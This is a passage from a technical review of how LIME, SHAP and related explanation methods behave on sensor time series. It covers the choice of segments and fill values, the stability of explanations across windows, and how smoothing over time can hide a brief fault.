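Limits on single channels also miss impossible combinations of values. When Burger ran LIME's own sampler on the six census columns, only 0.2% of the perturbed inputs broke a physical limit, but a detector of unusual records flagged 36% of the perturbed inputs, compared with 10% of real records. For the engine, a rule that the probes must agree to within 2 degrees would catch the impossible pairs, but someone would have to know the engine well enough to write that rule.

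### Any input, or only plausible ones?

The negative coefficient on probe B correctly describes the model's behaviour when the probes disagree. Whether it is an error depends on what the explanation is for. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which attribution method is correct "usually ill-posed", because each method rests on different assumptions.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this choice for Shapley values. Interventional values, which change a feature without regard to the others, are true to the model, while conditional values, which replace it with what is plausible given the others, are true to the data. For example, a model might add 0.01 to its score for each degree on probe A and ignore probe B. When both probes are 20 degrees hotter than average, interventional values give A 0.20 and B zero. Conditional values give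 each probe 0.10, because either reading is enough to predict the other.

Chen and colleagues tested interventional and conditional attributions on real data. In a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with the largest attribution. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. The conditional ranking included correlated features that the model barely used, and changing those had little effect on the prediction.

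The result was the opposite with cancer data. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then trained a lasso model to predict it. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because the lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, although they think most users want to understand the model itself.

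Frye and colleagues argue that explanations should use only plausible inputs. Two models that give the same output on all real data can get different interventional explanations because they differ on inputs that never occur. The researchers retrained an income model so that changing a person's recorded sex no longer affected its output. The retrained model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but the interventional importance of sex fell to zero. Conditional values remained similar for the two models. The researchers think the retrained model has a hidden dependence on sex. Someone who cares about which columns the model uses directly could reply that it doesn't use that column, and that the interventional explanation is correct.

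Conditional values are also harder to compute than interventional values because they require modeling how the features depend on one another, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists as a disadvantage. Frye and colleagues offer two methods. The first trains a generator once per dataset and can use it for any model. The second trains a separate network to predict the explained model's average output from partial inputs. The second method was more accurate on all four of their datasets and needed about a tenth as many queries, but its network has to be retrained for every new model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both conditional and interventional values have serious problems.

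Some researchers have looked for a compromise. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) applies the interventional approach only in the region where the model had data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separately reports the model's use of a feature and the effect of that feature's dependence on others.

A hardware fault can make sensors produce readings that would otherwise be implausible. If probe B sticks at a low temperature while the engine heats up, the probes will disagree widely and the mismatch penalty will raise the fault score. An engineer preparing for such failures should perturb the probes separately, ideally with the patterns that real faults produce. But an engineer who wants to know why the score rose while both probes were working needs a surrogate that matches the model on normal readings, and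 should test it on recorded readings not used to fit it.

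## How do the choice of segments and fill values change the explanation?

Before querying the model, an engineer has to decide where to cut the signal and what values should replace the segments that the explainer switches off. Both choices change what the coefficients measure, so more queries can't correct a bad choice.

### Fine segments and coarse segments

Suppose the stair climber's classifier responds to a foot strike that lasts five readings, or 0.1 seconds, on the vertical axis. If the strike falls within a 16-reading segment, its five readings share one coefficient with 11 others that made no difference, so the explanation can't show which readings mattered. If the cuts between segments land at random, one will split the strike a quarter of the time with 16-reading segments and half of the time with eight-reading segments.

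Finer segments locate the strike more precisely, but the regression has more coefficients to estimate from the same number of queries. Finer segments also split events that matter only as a whole, which shrinks LIME's coefficients just as spreading a shape over several superpixels does. If a complete stride raises the classifier's output by 0.75 and a partial one has no effect, cutting the stride into eight segments leaves each with a coefficient of 0.006 under coin-flip masks and equal weights. An engineer could conclude that the classifier ignores the stride. KernelSHAP is less prone to this problem because its attributions must add up to 0.75, so each segment gets about 0.09.

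### Cutting where the signal changes

Schlegel and colleagues designed most of TS-MULE's segmentations to cut a series according to patterns in the signal. Three of them start from the matrix profile, which lists how far each short stretch of a series is from the most similar stretch elsewhere in it. The values are low for recurring patterns and high for unusual ones. One method cuts where the matrix profile changes most steeply, and the other two group stretches with similar values. A fourth uses SAX, a technique for turning a series into letters. It divides the range of readings into levels, treats each unbroken run at one level as a segment, and adds levels until there are roughly as many segments as the user wants.

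TS-MULE also offers windows that grow exponentially towards the end of the series. On a 72-step input, the last window covers more than half of the steps. Schlegel and colleagues consider the extra weight on recent readings a benefit, but all the readings in that window get the same attribution. That is a drawback for a forecasting model, which may depend mostly on the last few readings.

To test the segmentations, Schlegel and colleagues replaced the readings with the highest attributions and measured how much worse the forecasts became. They divided this by the change after replacing readings at random, so a score above 1 means the attributions did better than chance. With zeros as the replacement, equal windows worked well on air-quality inputs of 24 steps, while cutting at steep changes in the matrix profile worked better on traffic inputs of 72 steps. None of the new segmentations seemed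 to work for one of the three traffic models, which was also much less accurate than the other two. Schlegel and colleagues call the results preliminary. The scores may be too high for every segmentation, because high attributions come in blocks and random readings are scattered, and replacing a block can harm a forecast more than replacing the same number of scattered readings.

Sivill and Flach (2022), in *LIMESegment*, changed LIME's segments, fill values and distance measure. Lecture slides from the University of Würzburg describe the steps. The software moves a short window along the series and matches each position with the one whose readings correlate most strongly with its own. It keeps neighbouring positions together as long as each one's best match is the next one along, and cuts the series where the best match jumps elsewhere. It then merges windows with whichever neighbour has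 the more similar ratio of mean to standard deviation, until it reaches the number of segments the user chose. To set the weights, it measures distance by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one series in time to line it up with another before comparing their readings. According to the slides, nobody has analysed the method theoretically.

Sivill and Flach report that LIMESegment outperformed earlier versions of LIME for time series. In *InteDisUX*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it against two of those versions on 12 single-channel datasets, with five neural networks for each. They used two scores from the LIMESegment paper. Faithfulness measures how much, on average, altering the segment with the largest attribution lowers the model's confidence in the correct class. Robustness measures how often adding a little noise to the input leaves the explanation unchanged.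 LIMESegment was more faithful than both earlier versions on 10 of the 12 datasets and more robust on 11.

Long segments make it easier to do well on both scores, though, and LIMESegment had only three segments per series in these tests. Altering a third of a recording is likely to lower a model's confidence, and an explanation with three coefficients has few ways to change. In the stair climber's window, a third of one axis would be about 43 readings, or 0.85 seconds.

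Tran and colleagues object instead that three segments give the regression too little data. Three segments allow only eight masks, and LIMESegment always fills a given segment in the same way, so its 100 perturbed inputs contained at most eight different ones. But once the sample includes all eight, more data would only repeat them and would not help. The drawback of using three segments is the lost detail.

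### Eight ways to cut a series

Papadeas and colleagues compared equal-length segments with those from seven methods that detect changes in the signal, including LIMESegment's. They explained four classifiers on five datasets: hand gestures recorded by an accelerometer, eye movements, a weightlifting exercise, the brightness of stars, and an actor drawing or pointing a gun. In most cases the choice of segmentation made little difference to the scores. Equal-length segments usually did as well as the alternatives or better, and they are trivial to compute. The other methods often produced segments of similar lengths.

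The main exception was the star data with ResNet, a convolutional network. Three of the methods cut these series into very uneven segments. Explanations from these methods scored worse than the rest when the test replaced important readings with random noise, but better when it replaced them with the overall mean. The best segmentation therefore depended on which replacement values the test used.

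Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method of choosing them. This is plausible but has less support than their finding about equal lengths, because they break their results down by method, classifier and fill value rather than by number of segments. They computed Shapley values by switching segments on in randomly sampled orders, without fitting a regression, so their comparison is evidence about which segments make useful units but not about how easily a surrogate overfits them.

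### What zero means

The same fill value can mean different things depending on whether the explainer works before or after normalisation. Engineers commonly normalise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$x'=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Once each channel is centered on its mean, a zero stands for the channel's average reading. In the uncentered data, a zero is a reading on the sensor's own scale, and for the vertical axis of a phone at the waist, a steady zero would mean free fall or a failed sensor.

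For example, an engine's temperature might average 600 degrees with a standard deviation of 20. In one sensor window it stays at 640 degrees, and the explainer cuts the window into eight segments. The model's fault score rises by 0.05 for each standard deviation that the window's average temperature is above 600 degrees.

| Fill value | Temperature in the filled segment | Attribution of each segment |
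|---|---|---|
| Zero, before normalisation | 0 degrees | 0.20 |
| Zero, after normalisation | 600 degrees | 0.0125 |
| One, after normalisation | 620 degrees | 0.00625 |
| The segment's own mean | 640 degrees | 0 |

All four explanations are correct. The first compares the hot engine with one whose temperature sensor has failed, and the second compares it with an engine at its usual temperature. The fourth removes only the fluctuations within a segment, which don't affect this model's output. Because the model is linear, the surrogate fits perfectly in the first three cases, so a fidelity score would not show that an engineer had picked the wrong comparison.

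Filling a segment with the channel's average can produce an impossible value when the channel records categories. The turbofan model that Solís-Martín and colleagues explained takes the flight's class as an input, which is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the flight's duration. After normalisation, a fill value of zero stands for the average class, which might be 2.3.

### The turbofan study

In their 2023 study, Solís-Martín and colleagues showed how much the fill value can affect an explanation's scores. Their model of engine life was a convolutional network whose inputs had 20 channels and 160 time steps. They explained its predictions for 256 samples held out of training, trying five fill values each for LIME and SHAP.

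The identity score measures how often the explainer gives identical explanations for identical inputs. A score of 1 means it always did, and 0.004 corresponds to one sample in 256. The stability score is the rank correlation between how far apart different inputs are and how far apart their explanations are, so it is high when similar inputs get similar explanations.

| Method | Fill value | Identity | Stability |
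|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | zero | 1.000 | 0.554 |
| LIME | one | 1.000 | 0.349 |
| LIME | segment's mean | 0.004 | 0.130 |
| LIME | normal noise | 0.008 | 0.131 |
| LIME | uniform noise | 0.012 | 0.109 |
| SHAP | zero | 1.000 | 0.226 |
| SHAP | one | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| SHAP | segment's mean | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| Grad-CAM | none | 1.000 | 0.653 |

Solís-Martín and colleagues normalised every channel, so a fill value of zero is the channel's average. Changing LIME's fill value from zero to the segment's mean lowered its stability score from 0.554 to 0.130, below that of SHAP with zeros, and its identity score from 1 to almost 0. A segment's mean is fixed, so randomness in the fill value can't explain these drops, and the study gives no other explanation.

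Grad-CAM had the highest stability. It builds a heat map from the gradients at one of the network's inner layers, so it needs access to the model's internals. Solís-Martín and colleagues adapted it to time series and reported the best result from a search over layers and settings, which gave it an advantage over LIME and SHAP. LIME with zeros scored 0.835 on selectivity, against 0.741 for Grad-CAM. Selectivity measures how the prediction error grows as the tester removes features, starting with the most important. The study gives setting features to zero as an example of removal, and a test that does this would favour explanations built with zeros.

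An explanation can score high on identity and stability and still be wrong, just as DLIME's perfect repeatability didn't make its explanations right. For example, software that returned the sensor readings as their own attributions would score a perfect 1 on both measures.

### Fill values that suit the channel

Sivill and Flach tried to make LIMESegment's fill values realistic. The software breaks the series down into frequencies over time, looks for a frequency band that is strong and steady throughout, and converts that band back into a signal. It replaces the segments it switches off with this background signal. In principle, this would remove an unusual knock from a machine's recording but keep its usual hum.

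*Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks for Pre-Symptomatic Pathogen Exposure Detection* (Richards, 2023), an undergraduate project, extended LIMESegment to several channels of data from wearable devices. The models used a week of readings to detect whether someone had been exposed to a virus. The background signal used to replace segments looked reasonable for heart rate and a measure of stress, but for step counts it showed people taking steps while asleep. It was jagged for an energy score that normally changes smoothly, and it was least realistic for a channel that records only whether the wearer is asleep or awake. Richards suggests using a different kind of replacement for each type of channel, which for the sleep channel might mean switching to the opposite state.

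The explanations also scored 0% on robustness in every reported trial, although the added noise had a standard deviation of only a millionth of the channel's own. Noise that small would hardly affect most models, so it is more likely that the explanations varied from run to run anyway, or that the test counted even the tiniest difference as a change. Altering the most important segment barely lowered the models' confidence and sometimes raised it.

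Another way to get plausible fill values is to average the training series at each time step. Papadeas and colleagues compared this average with zeros and usually found little difference. For MiniRocket, a classifier that applies many convolutions to a series, the average did better on the gun and weightlifting data in a test that swaps important readings for those of another class. On the gun data, though, zeros did better in a second test that corrupts readings with noise or means.

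Papadeas and colleagues favor the average as the fill value, partly because all-zero readings may never occur in the data. They also show that the second test can fail. For one set of explanations, the classifier's accuracy should have kept falling as the test corrupted more readings, but it fell slightly and then rose again.

Even a plausible value can leave a sudden jump where the filled segment meets the recorded readings, and a model may respond to the jump. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by drawing a straight line between the readings at the segment's two ends. When zeros replaced the line in a test on heartbeats, the average precision of the explanations fell from 0.84 to 0.77. A straight line also keeps the segment's overall level, so for the engine that stayed at 640 degrees it would give every segment an attribution of zero, just as the segment's mean does.

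### A vibration that looks like isolated moments

Some features of a signal span multiple segments. If a machine vibrates steadily throughout a window and the explainer switches off one of eight equal segments, seven eighths of the vibration remains. Each segment may then get a small attribution even if the vibration determines the model's output.

The explainer can switch off frequencies instead of time segments, without needing a new model. The software converts the series into frequencies with a Fourier transform, alters them, and converts the result back into a series before running the model. In *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025) compared these explanations with ordinary ones to see whether both pointed to the same feature.

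Their test relies on the uncertainty principle, which says that a signal can't be concentrated both in time and in frequency. If a series has $N$ time steps, $N_t$ of its values are non-zero and $N_f$ of its frequencies are non-zero, then

$$N_t\,N_f\ge N$$

In a series of 128 time steps, a spike at a single step contains all 128 frequencies, while a pure vibration contains only one or two but spans nearly the whole series.

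Attributions are rarely exactly zero, so Rezaei and colleagues use a version that allows for small leftovers:

$$N_t\,N_f\ge N\bigl(1-(\epsilon_t+\epsilon_f)\bigr)^2$$

Each set of attributions is first scaled so that its squares add up to 1. $N_t$ now counts only the time steps with the largest attributions, and $\epsilon_t$ is the square root of the sum of the squared attributions at the other steps. $N_f$ and $\epsilon_f$ are the same quantities for frequencies. With 128 time steps and $\epsilon_t = \epsilon_f = 0.1$, the product $N_t N_f$ must be at least 82. If one explanation highlights ten time steps and the other five frequencies, the product is only 50, so the two can't be describing the same feature.

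Two explanations can break the bound and both be correct. If a model responds to both a brief spike and a steady vibration, one explanation may show the spike and the other the vibration. Explanations that stay within the bound may still disagree.

Rezaei and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on five types of neural network, using artificial series and recordings of heartbeats, air quality, traffic and other signals. LIME broke the bound for 64% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the network and dataset, even on artificial series that contained only a brief pattern or only a steady frequency. The other methods broke it much less often in most of the tests, and the method that uses only the model's gradient at the input never broke it.

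The paper attributes this to LIME keeping only a few features, whatever the signal contains. In one example, the series contained a steady wave, but LIME's time-domain explanation consisted of a few isolated moments. An engineer could mistake these for brief events in the machine.

The software may have made this worse. Rezaei and colleagues used Captum's version of LIME, which makes 25 queries by default. If they kept that default, the explanations of their 1,000-step heartbeat recordings could highlight at most 24 time steps and 24 frequencies. The product of these two counts is at most 576, so the explanations would have violated the bound on every recording, no matter what the model had learned.

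One remedy is to run LIME many times with different random seeds and average the attributions. Each run picks out a different part of a long wave, while a brief pattern should appear in the same place every time. In one example, averaging 100 runs restored the whole wave and removed some spurious frequencies. This takes 100 times as many queries, and we can't tell from one example how many runs other signals would need.

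Neither time steps nor frequencies are ideal units for explaining a vibration that begins partway through a window. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) presents a framework that lets existing perturbation methods work on features that combine time and frequency.

### Segments that depend on the model or the classes

Most of the methods so far choose segments from the signal alone. Tran and colleagues' InteDisUX also uses the model. It starts with many small segments of equal length and scores each by integrated gradients, a method that follows the model's gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the real one. It then tries merging each pair of neighbouring segments and picks the merge that makes the surrounding segments most distinct from one another, as long as neither distinctness nor faithfulness falls. It repeats this until no merge qualifies, so the number of segments can vary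 between inputs.

InteDisUX doesn't fit a regression or draw random perturbed inputs, so it can't overfit a sample of queries as LIME can. But unlike LIME, it needs the model's gradients. The user also still has to choose a reference input, and using zeros for it raises the same question as using zeros as a fill value.

InteDisUX was more faithful than LIMESegment on all 12 datasets and more robust on eight. The faithfulness result is less impressive because InteDisUX uses the faithfulness score to decide which segments to merge. A fairer comparison kept LIMESegment's segments and replaced only its regression with integrated gradients. This improved faithfulness on 11 of the 12 datasets but robustness on only five. When Tran and colleagues increased the number of initial segments, the explanations became more faithful but usually less robust.

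ShapeX, Huang and colleagues' method, learns shapelets from training data. These are short patterns that help tell the classes apart, such as the sharp peak in a heartbeat. To explain a new series, ShapeX uses the stretches that resemble each shapelet as segments. It then estimates the segments' Shapley values without a surrogate, and saves time by using only combinations of segments that are connected in time.

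Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on 112 single-channel datasets by corrupting the readings to which it gave the lowest attributions. If those readings are unimportant, the classifier should remain accurate. On average, it remained more accurate when ShapeX chose the readings than when any other method they tested did. On two datasets, replacing the learned segments with equal-length ones made the results clearly worse.

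This does not necessarily contradict Papadeas and colleagues, because the seven alternatives in their comparison looked for changes in the signal without using information about which patterns separate the classes. ShapeX learns those patterns in advance, but it needs a separate training stage and has several settings that may need tuning for each dataset. Huang and colleagues also developed it for single-channel series, so it would have to be extended to handle the stair climber's three axes.

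In the heartbeat test, Huang and colleagues compared the explanations with the parts of the signal that matter for a medical diagnosis, but a classifier might rely on something else. Such a case could be hard to spot because ShapeX learns its shapelets from the correct class labels rather than from the classifier's outputs. If the stair climber's classifier had learned to recognise a slight tilt of the phone, shapelets trained to find strides might not give the tilt its own segment.

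## Does the explanation of one reading hold for the next?

Even with suitable segments and enough queries, an engineer can get one explanation for a sensor window and a very different one for the next. In the earlier example, moving the stair climber's window by two time steps shifted the attribution from the vertical axis to the forward axis. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) warns that LIME's explanations of consecutive time steps can vary drastically even if the model is stable.

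Some of the change may come from where the explainer cuts the window into segments. If it cuts at the same positions in every window, each segment of the second window covers readings from two time steps later, and a foot strike near a cut can end up in a different segment. Before comparing the two explanations, the engineer should shift the cuts so that each segment covers the same readings in both windows.

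### The local Lipschitz measure

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of how quickly an explanation changes with its input:

$$\hat L(x_i)=\max_{x_j\in B_\epsilon(x_i)}\frac{\lVert e(x_i)-e(x_j)\rVert_2}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert_2}$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of attributions for input $x$, and $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ is a small neighbourhood of $x_i$. The measure is named after Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. Suppose the vertical axis's attribution falls from 0.20 to 0.05 while the forward axis's rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The two explanations are then 0.21 apart. If the windows are 0.1 apart, dividing the first distance by the second gives a ratio of 2.1. The software searches the neighbourhood for the input with the highest ratio. A second version considers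 only recorded inputs, which suits categories and other data that can't change by small amounts.

Changing the units of raw sensor data can make the same explanations look more stable under Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's stability measure, although they call it unitless. It can also change the effect of LIME's kernel. An explainer that returned the same attributions for every input would score zero, the best possible result. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also warns that minimising sensitivity alone can produce a constant, trivial explanation.

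The measure also counts sampling error as a response to the input. Suppose each of 24 attributions has a standard deviation of 0.04 between seeds. The explanations from two runs on the same window would be about 0.28 apart. If the software draws new masks for every input, sampling error alone gives a ratio of 2.8 for windows 0.1 apart and 28 for windows 0.01 apart.

### LIME and SHAP against gradient-based methods

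In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used this measure to compare LIME and SHAP with gradient-based methods on a network that reads handwritten digits. Small changes to the digits affected every method's explanations, LIME's most, although the network's probability barely changed in their examples. They concluded that methods that perturb the input are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones. Their search tried only 40 inputs for LIME and SHAP, against 200 for the other methods, so it may have understated how unstable those two are.

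Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, ran a similar comparison on sensor recordings. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the data's own and measured the average change in the explanation. These are their results for a ResNet, in ten-thousandths:

| Recording | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine noise | 3.6 | 13.2 | 81.6 | 51.7 | 108.8 |
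| Hand movements | 17.9 | 160.2 | 174.9 | 177.2 | 201.9 |
| Heartbeats | 22.6 | 35.7 | 160.5 | 188.4 | 237.5 |
| Kitchen appliances | 3.3 | 1.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 | 87.3 |

LIME and KernelSHAP again did badly, but the table doesn't suggest that perturbing the input is the cause. Occlusion also perturbs the input, by hiding one stretch at a time, and it was among the most stable methods. GradientSHAP, which takes gradients at randomly chosen points, was about as unstable as LIME.

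Random sampling explains these results better. Rezaei and Liu used Captum with default settings where possible, and its LIME and KernelSHAP query the model only 25 times by default. Much of the change in those two columns might have appeared even without noise in the readings.

### Is the explainer or the model at fault?

Jobson (2022), in *Want robust explanations?*, argues that LIME's explanations are unstable because the model's predictions are jagged. To test this, Jobson smoothed a random forest's predictions of house prices by averaging them over 100 noisy copies of each input. A version of the Lipschitz score fell by only about 6%, from 2.78 to 2.60, so jaggedness on the scale of that noise explains little of the score, though Jobson calls the improvement substantial. The smoothed forest is also a different model from the original, so an explanation of one may not hold for the other.

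If a model responds differently to two similar readings, a faithful explanation has to change too. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) therefore argues that we should demand robust explanations only of robust models. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the stability an explanation needs depends on its purpose. For debugging, they accept explanations that include the model's erratic behaviour, but they think that understanding what the model has learned about the world may require an explanation even more stable than the model.

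There is theoretical support for blaming both. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input. It shows that the Lipschitz constant of the explanation is at most

$$L=\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the model's steepest slope. A model that is twice as steep doubles the limit, and so does an explainer that uses half as much noise.

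Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for exact SHAP values in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*. If the model's output differs by at most 0.01 between two windows, and also between their masked copies, the two lists of 24 attributions can be at most about 0.098 apart. The condition on masked copies is hard to meet, because a model whose output varies smoothly across real readings can still change sharply across partly overwritten ones. In their experiments, all three explainers tested gave more stable explanations for networks trained to be smoother.

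Khan and colleagues also describe a case where the explainer is clearly the source of the problem. Tabular LIME groups values into bins, so two almost identical readings on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different explanations, however smooth the model is.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes stability measures meant to account for the model's behaviour. One divides the percentage change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. This can still penalise a faithful explanation if the model reaches the same output in two different ways. Another divides by the change in the network's internal representation, which requires access to the network. Both are sensitive to small changes in tiny attributions, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as a 200% change.

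An explanation method can be unstable and still accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested explainers on simple models whose correct attributions were known. LIME appeared to be the least robust method but gave the most accurate explanations.

### Comparing windows with seeds

An engineer can find out how much of a change is due to sampling by explaining each window several times with different seeds. Suppose an attribution has a standard deviation of 0.04 between seeds. The difference between two independent runs on the same window then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\times0.04$, or about 0.057. If the attribution is 0.20 in one window and 0.12 in the next, sampling alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. Across all 24 attributions, the largest difference due to sampling would typically be about 0.13.

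Averaging over $R$ seeds for each window reduces the standard deviation of the difference to

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds. With 20 seeds per window this is 0.013, so a drop of 0.08 is very unlikely to be chance. Since there are 24 attributions to compare, a reasonable rule would be to ignore differences below about 0.04. The engineer should estimate $s$ separately for each attribution. In Conti and colleagues' experiments, the distributions of the less important features tended to overlap more, so their order was less certain.

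Comparing the explanations of the two windows takes less computation when both use the same masks, because most of the sampling error cancels if the model responds similarly to both windows. But both explanations could then contain the same accidental attribution, so sharing masks can't replace repeating the runs with new seeds.

If the change is too large to be sampling error, the explainer may still have caused it by using different bins, cuts or fill values for the two windows. The engineer can rule this out by using the same settings for both. Any remaining change comes from how the model responds to the perturbed inputs.

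To get a first idea of whether the model also responds differently to the two recorded windows, the engineer can run it four times, on each window with and without the disputed segment. If filling a forward-axis segment lowers the output by 0.02 in the first window and by 0.15 in the second, the difference between the explanations is justified. If the output falls by the same amount in both, the difference arises only when other segments are missing too, and may reflect the model's behaviour on inputs that no phone would record.

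### Explanations built to hold over a region

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2023) introduced LINEX, which keeps only the attributions that hold across several samples from a neighbourhood. In their experiments, LINEX resamples one set of perturbed inputs to make two samples and fits a linear surrogate to each. The explanation is the sum of the two surrogates. The software refits them in turn, each to the error that the other leaves, and limits every coefficient to between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$.

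This limit removes coefficients whose sign differs between the two samples. If one sample alone gives a positive coefficient and the other a negative one, repeated refitting pushes the two to $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$, and they cancel. If the signs match, the sum settles at the coefficient closer to zero. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove this for independent features and a sufficiently loose penalty on the total size of the coefficients. For example, separate coefficients of 0.22 and 0.18 for the vertical axis would become 0.18, and coefficients of 0.10 and −0.04 for the forward axis would become zero.

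Dhurandhar and colleagues measured the surrogate's error at the explained input and its error at neighbouring inputs from the dataset. They also measured how much the coefficients changed between neighbours. These are some of their results for measurements of irises and images of clothing:

| Data | Method | Error at explained input | Error at neighbours | Change in coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
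| Irises | LIME | 0.015 | 0.132 | 0.319 |
| Irises | LIME, averaged over both samples | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.143 |
| Irises | LINEX | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| Clothing | MeLIME | 0.001 | 0.277 | 0.007 |
| Clothing | LINEX | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.002 |

MeLIME is a version of LIME that uses realistic perturbed inputs, as LINEX did for the clothing images. MeLIME's error was tiny at the explained image but 277 times as large at neighbouring images, which Dhurandhar and colleagues take as a sign that it may be overfitting. That seems right, but LINEX's error at the neighbours was slightly larger. LINEX made the coefficients more stable on the clothing images, but its explanations did not fit the neighbouring images any better. Across all datasets and measures, LINEX was significantly better than the alternatives in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in five.

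The iris result may partly reflect sampling error, because each explanation used only ten perturbed inputs. LINEX's two samples also come from the same neighbourhood, so with enough queries they would give nearly the same coefficients, leaving LINEX little to remove. An engineer who wants attributions that hold from one sensor window to the next would have to build the samples from different windows. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested LINEX on tables, images and text, but not on sensor recordings.

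LINEX needs no more queries than LIME but takes about 2.5 times as long to run. For 500 records from a medical survey, it took 47 seconds, compared with 18 for LIME.

A zero from LINEX can also be misleading, because it may mean that the model's response to a feature changes direction nearby, not that the model ignores the feature. Dhurandhar and colleagues show six clothing images that appear close to a class boundary. Hiding the 15% of pixels that MeLIME ranked highest changed the predicted class of all six, while hiding LINEX's top 15% changed none. The researchers say such failures are rare, but an engineer may be most interested in readings near a boundary, where a small change can turn a normal reading into an alarm.

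### How far does a surrogate stay accurate?

An engineer can report the range over which an explanation already holds instead of trying to widen it. Poyiadzi and colleagues call this range the surrogate's coverage and suggest showing users how the fit and the coefficients change as the range grows. In one experiment, they fitted 500 surrogates at each of many radii, using a new sample of 200 points for every surrogate. As the radius grew, accuracy generally fell and the surrogates varied slightly more. Plotting the average coefficients with their spread shows users whether a coefficient's change of sign is larger than the sampling error.

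Poyiadzi and colleagues refit the surrogate at every radius. To find out how long one explanation remains valid, the engineer should instead keep the surrogate fixed and test it on later windows. A surrogate fitted to masks gives the same output for every intact window, so the test has to use masked copies of the later windows. The engineer could test windows that start two, four, six or more time steps later, until the average squared error passes a chosen limit. If the error first passes the limit at eight time steps, the report could state that the explanation holds for shifts of up to six time steps, or 0.12 seconds. With 200 masks per window, testing ten later windows would take 2,000 queries.

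### How smoothing over time can hide a fault

Averaging the explanations of consecutive windows makes a display steadier, but it can also hide a brief fault. In the engine with two temperature probes, once probe A reads more than 2 degrees hotter than probe B, the fault score rises by 0.02 for each further degree. Suppose an engineer explains one window per second, without overlap, and a loose connection makes probe B read 32 degrees too low for one window while probe A stays at its usual temperature. The fault score rises by 0.60, and a faithful explanation attributes all of that to probe B.

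A moving average over ten windows gives 0.06 instead. If the display highlights only attributions above 0.10, it never highlights the fault. A moving median would remove the fault's attribution completely, and so would LINEX if the engineer built one sample from each of three or more successive windows.

Averaging over windows also reduces the attribution of a fault that appears in only one window more than it reduces the noise. If the fault's attribution is 0.60 and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.04, the fault stands out by 15 standard deviations. Averaging over ten windows divides the noise by about 3.2 but the fault's attribution by ten, so the fault stands out by fewer than five. Averaging ten seeds on the same window reduces the noise just as much and keeps the attribution at 0.60, but takes ten times as many queries.

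Most research on smoothing explanations averages over noisy copies of one input, which is safer because every copy of a faulty reading still contains the fault. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, this kind of smoothing makes explanations more stable and more faithful. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found that its method slightly lowered some explainers' faithfulness on the usual measures but significantly raised it on measures designed to allow for noise. The paper suggests that the unsmoothed explanations may have overfitted features that don't survive small changes to the input.

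Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that smoothing through a surrogate distorts explanations of image networks, and they measure the resulting loss of faithfulness. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that the right balance between faithfulness and robustness depends on the task. An engineer studying gradual wear might reasonably average explanations over many windows, but one looking for a loose connection needs to see the explanation for each window.

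## What changes when the sensor is a camera or a lidar?

Overwriting a stretch of accelerometer readings leaves a flat line or a sudden jump. Overwriting part of a camera image leaves a patch with a visible outline, which an image model may treat as an object. Deleting lidar points leaves a hole, which can look like open road or like the shadow behind a parked van. The surrogate may then reflect how the model responds to the patch or the hole instead of how it uses the original data.

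### Edges that no camera recorded

Superpixels tend to follow the outlines of objects, so a filled superpixel can keep the shape of whatever it hides. If an engineer blackens the superpixel that covers a pedestrian, the silhouette remains, and the model may still recognise a person. If it does, the surrogate gives that superpixel a coefficient near zero. Changing the fill colour doesn't reliably help. *Inpainting Insights* tried eight colours on a photograph of a band-aid, including black and several kinds of average, and LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them.

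The borders of the patches can also affect the coefficients. Suppose the fill is black and a model's score falls by 0.02 for every border between a black superpixel and a visible one, whatever the image shows. Under coin-flip masks with equal weights, hiding a superpixel creates as many of these borders as it removes, on average, so the coefficients are zero. The borders still add to the misfit, however. With 50 superpixels and 130 shared borders, the typical misfit is about 0.11.

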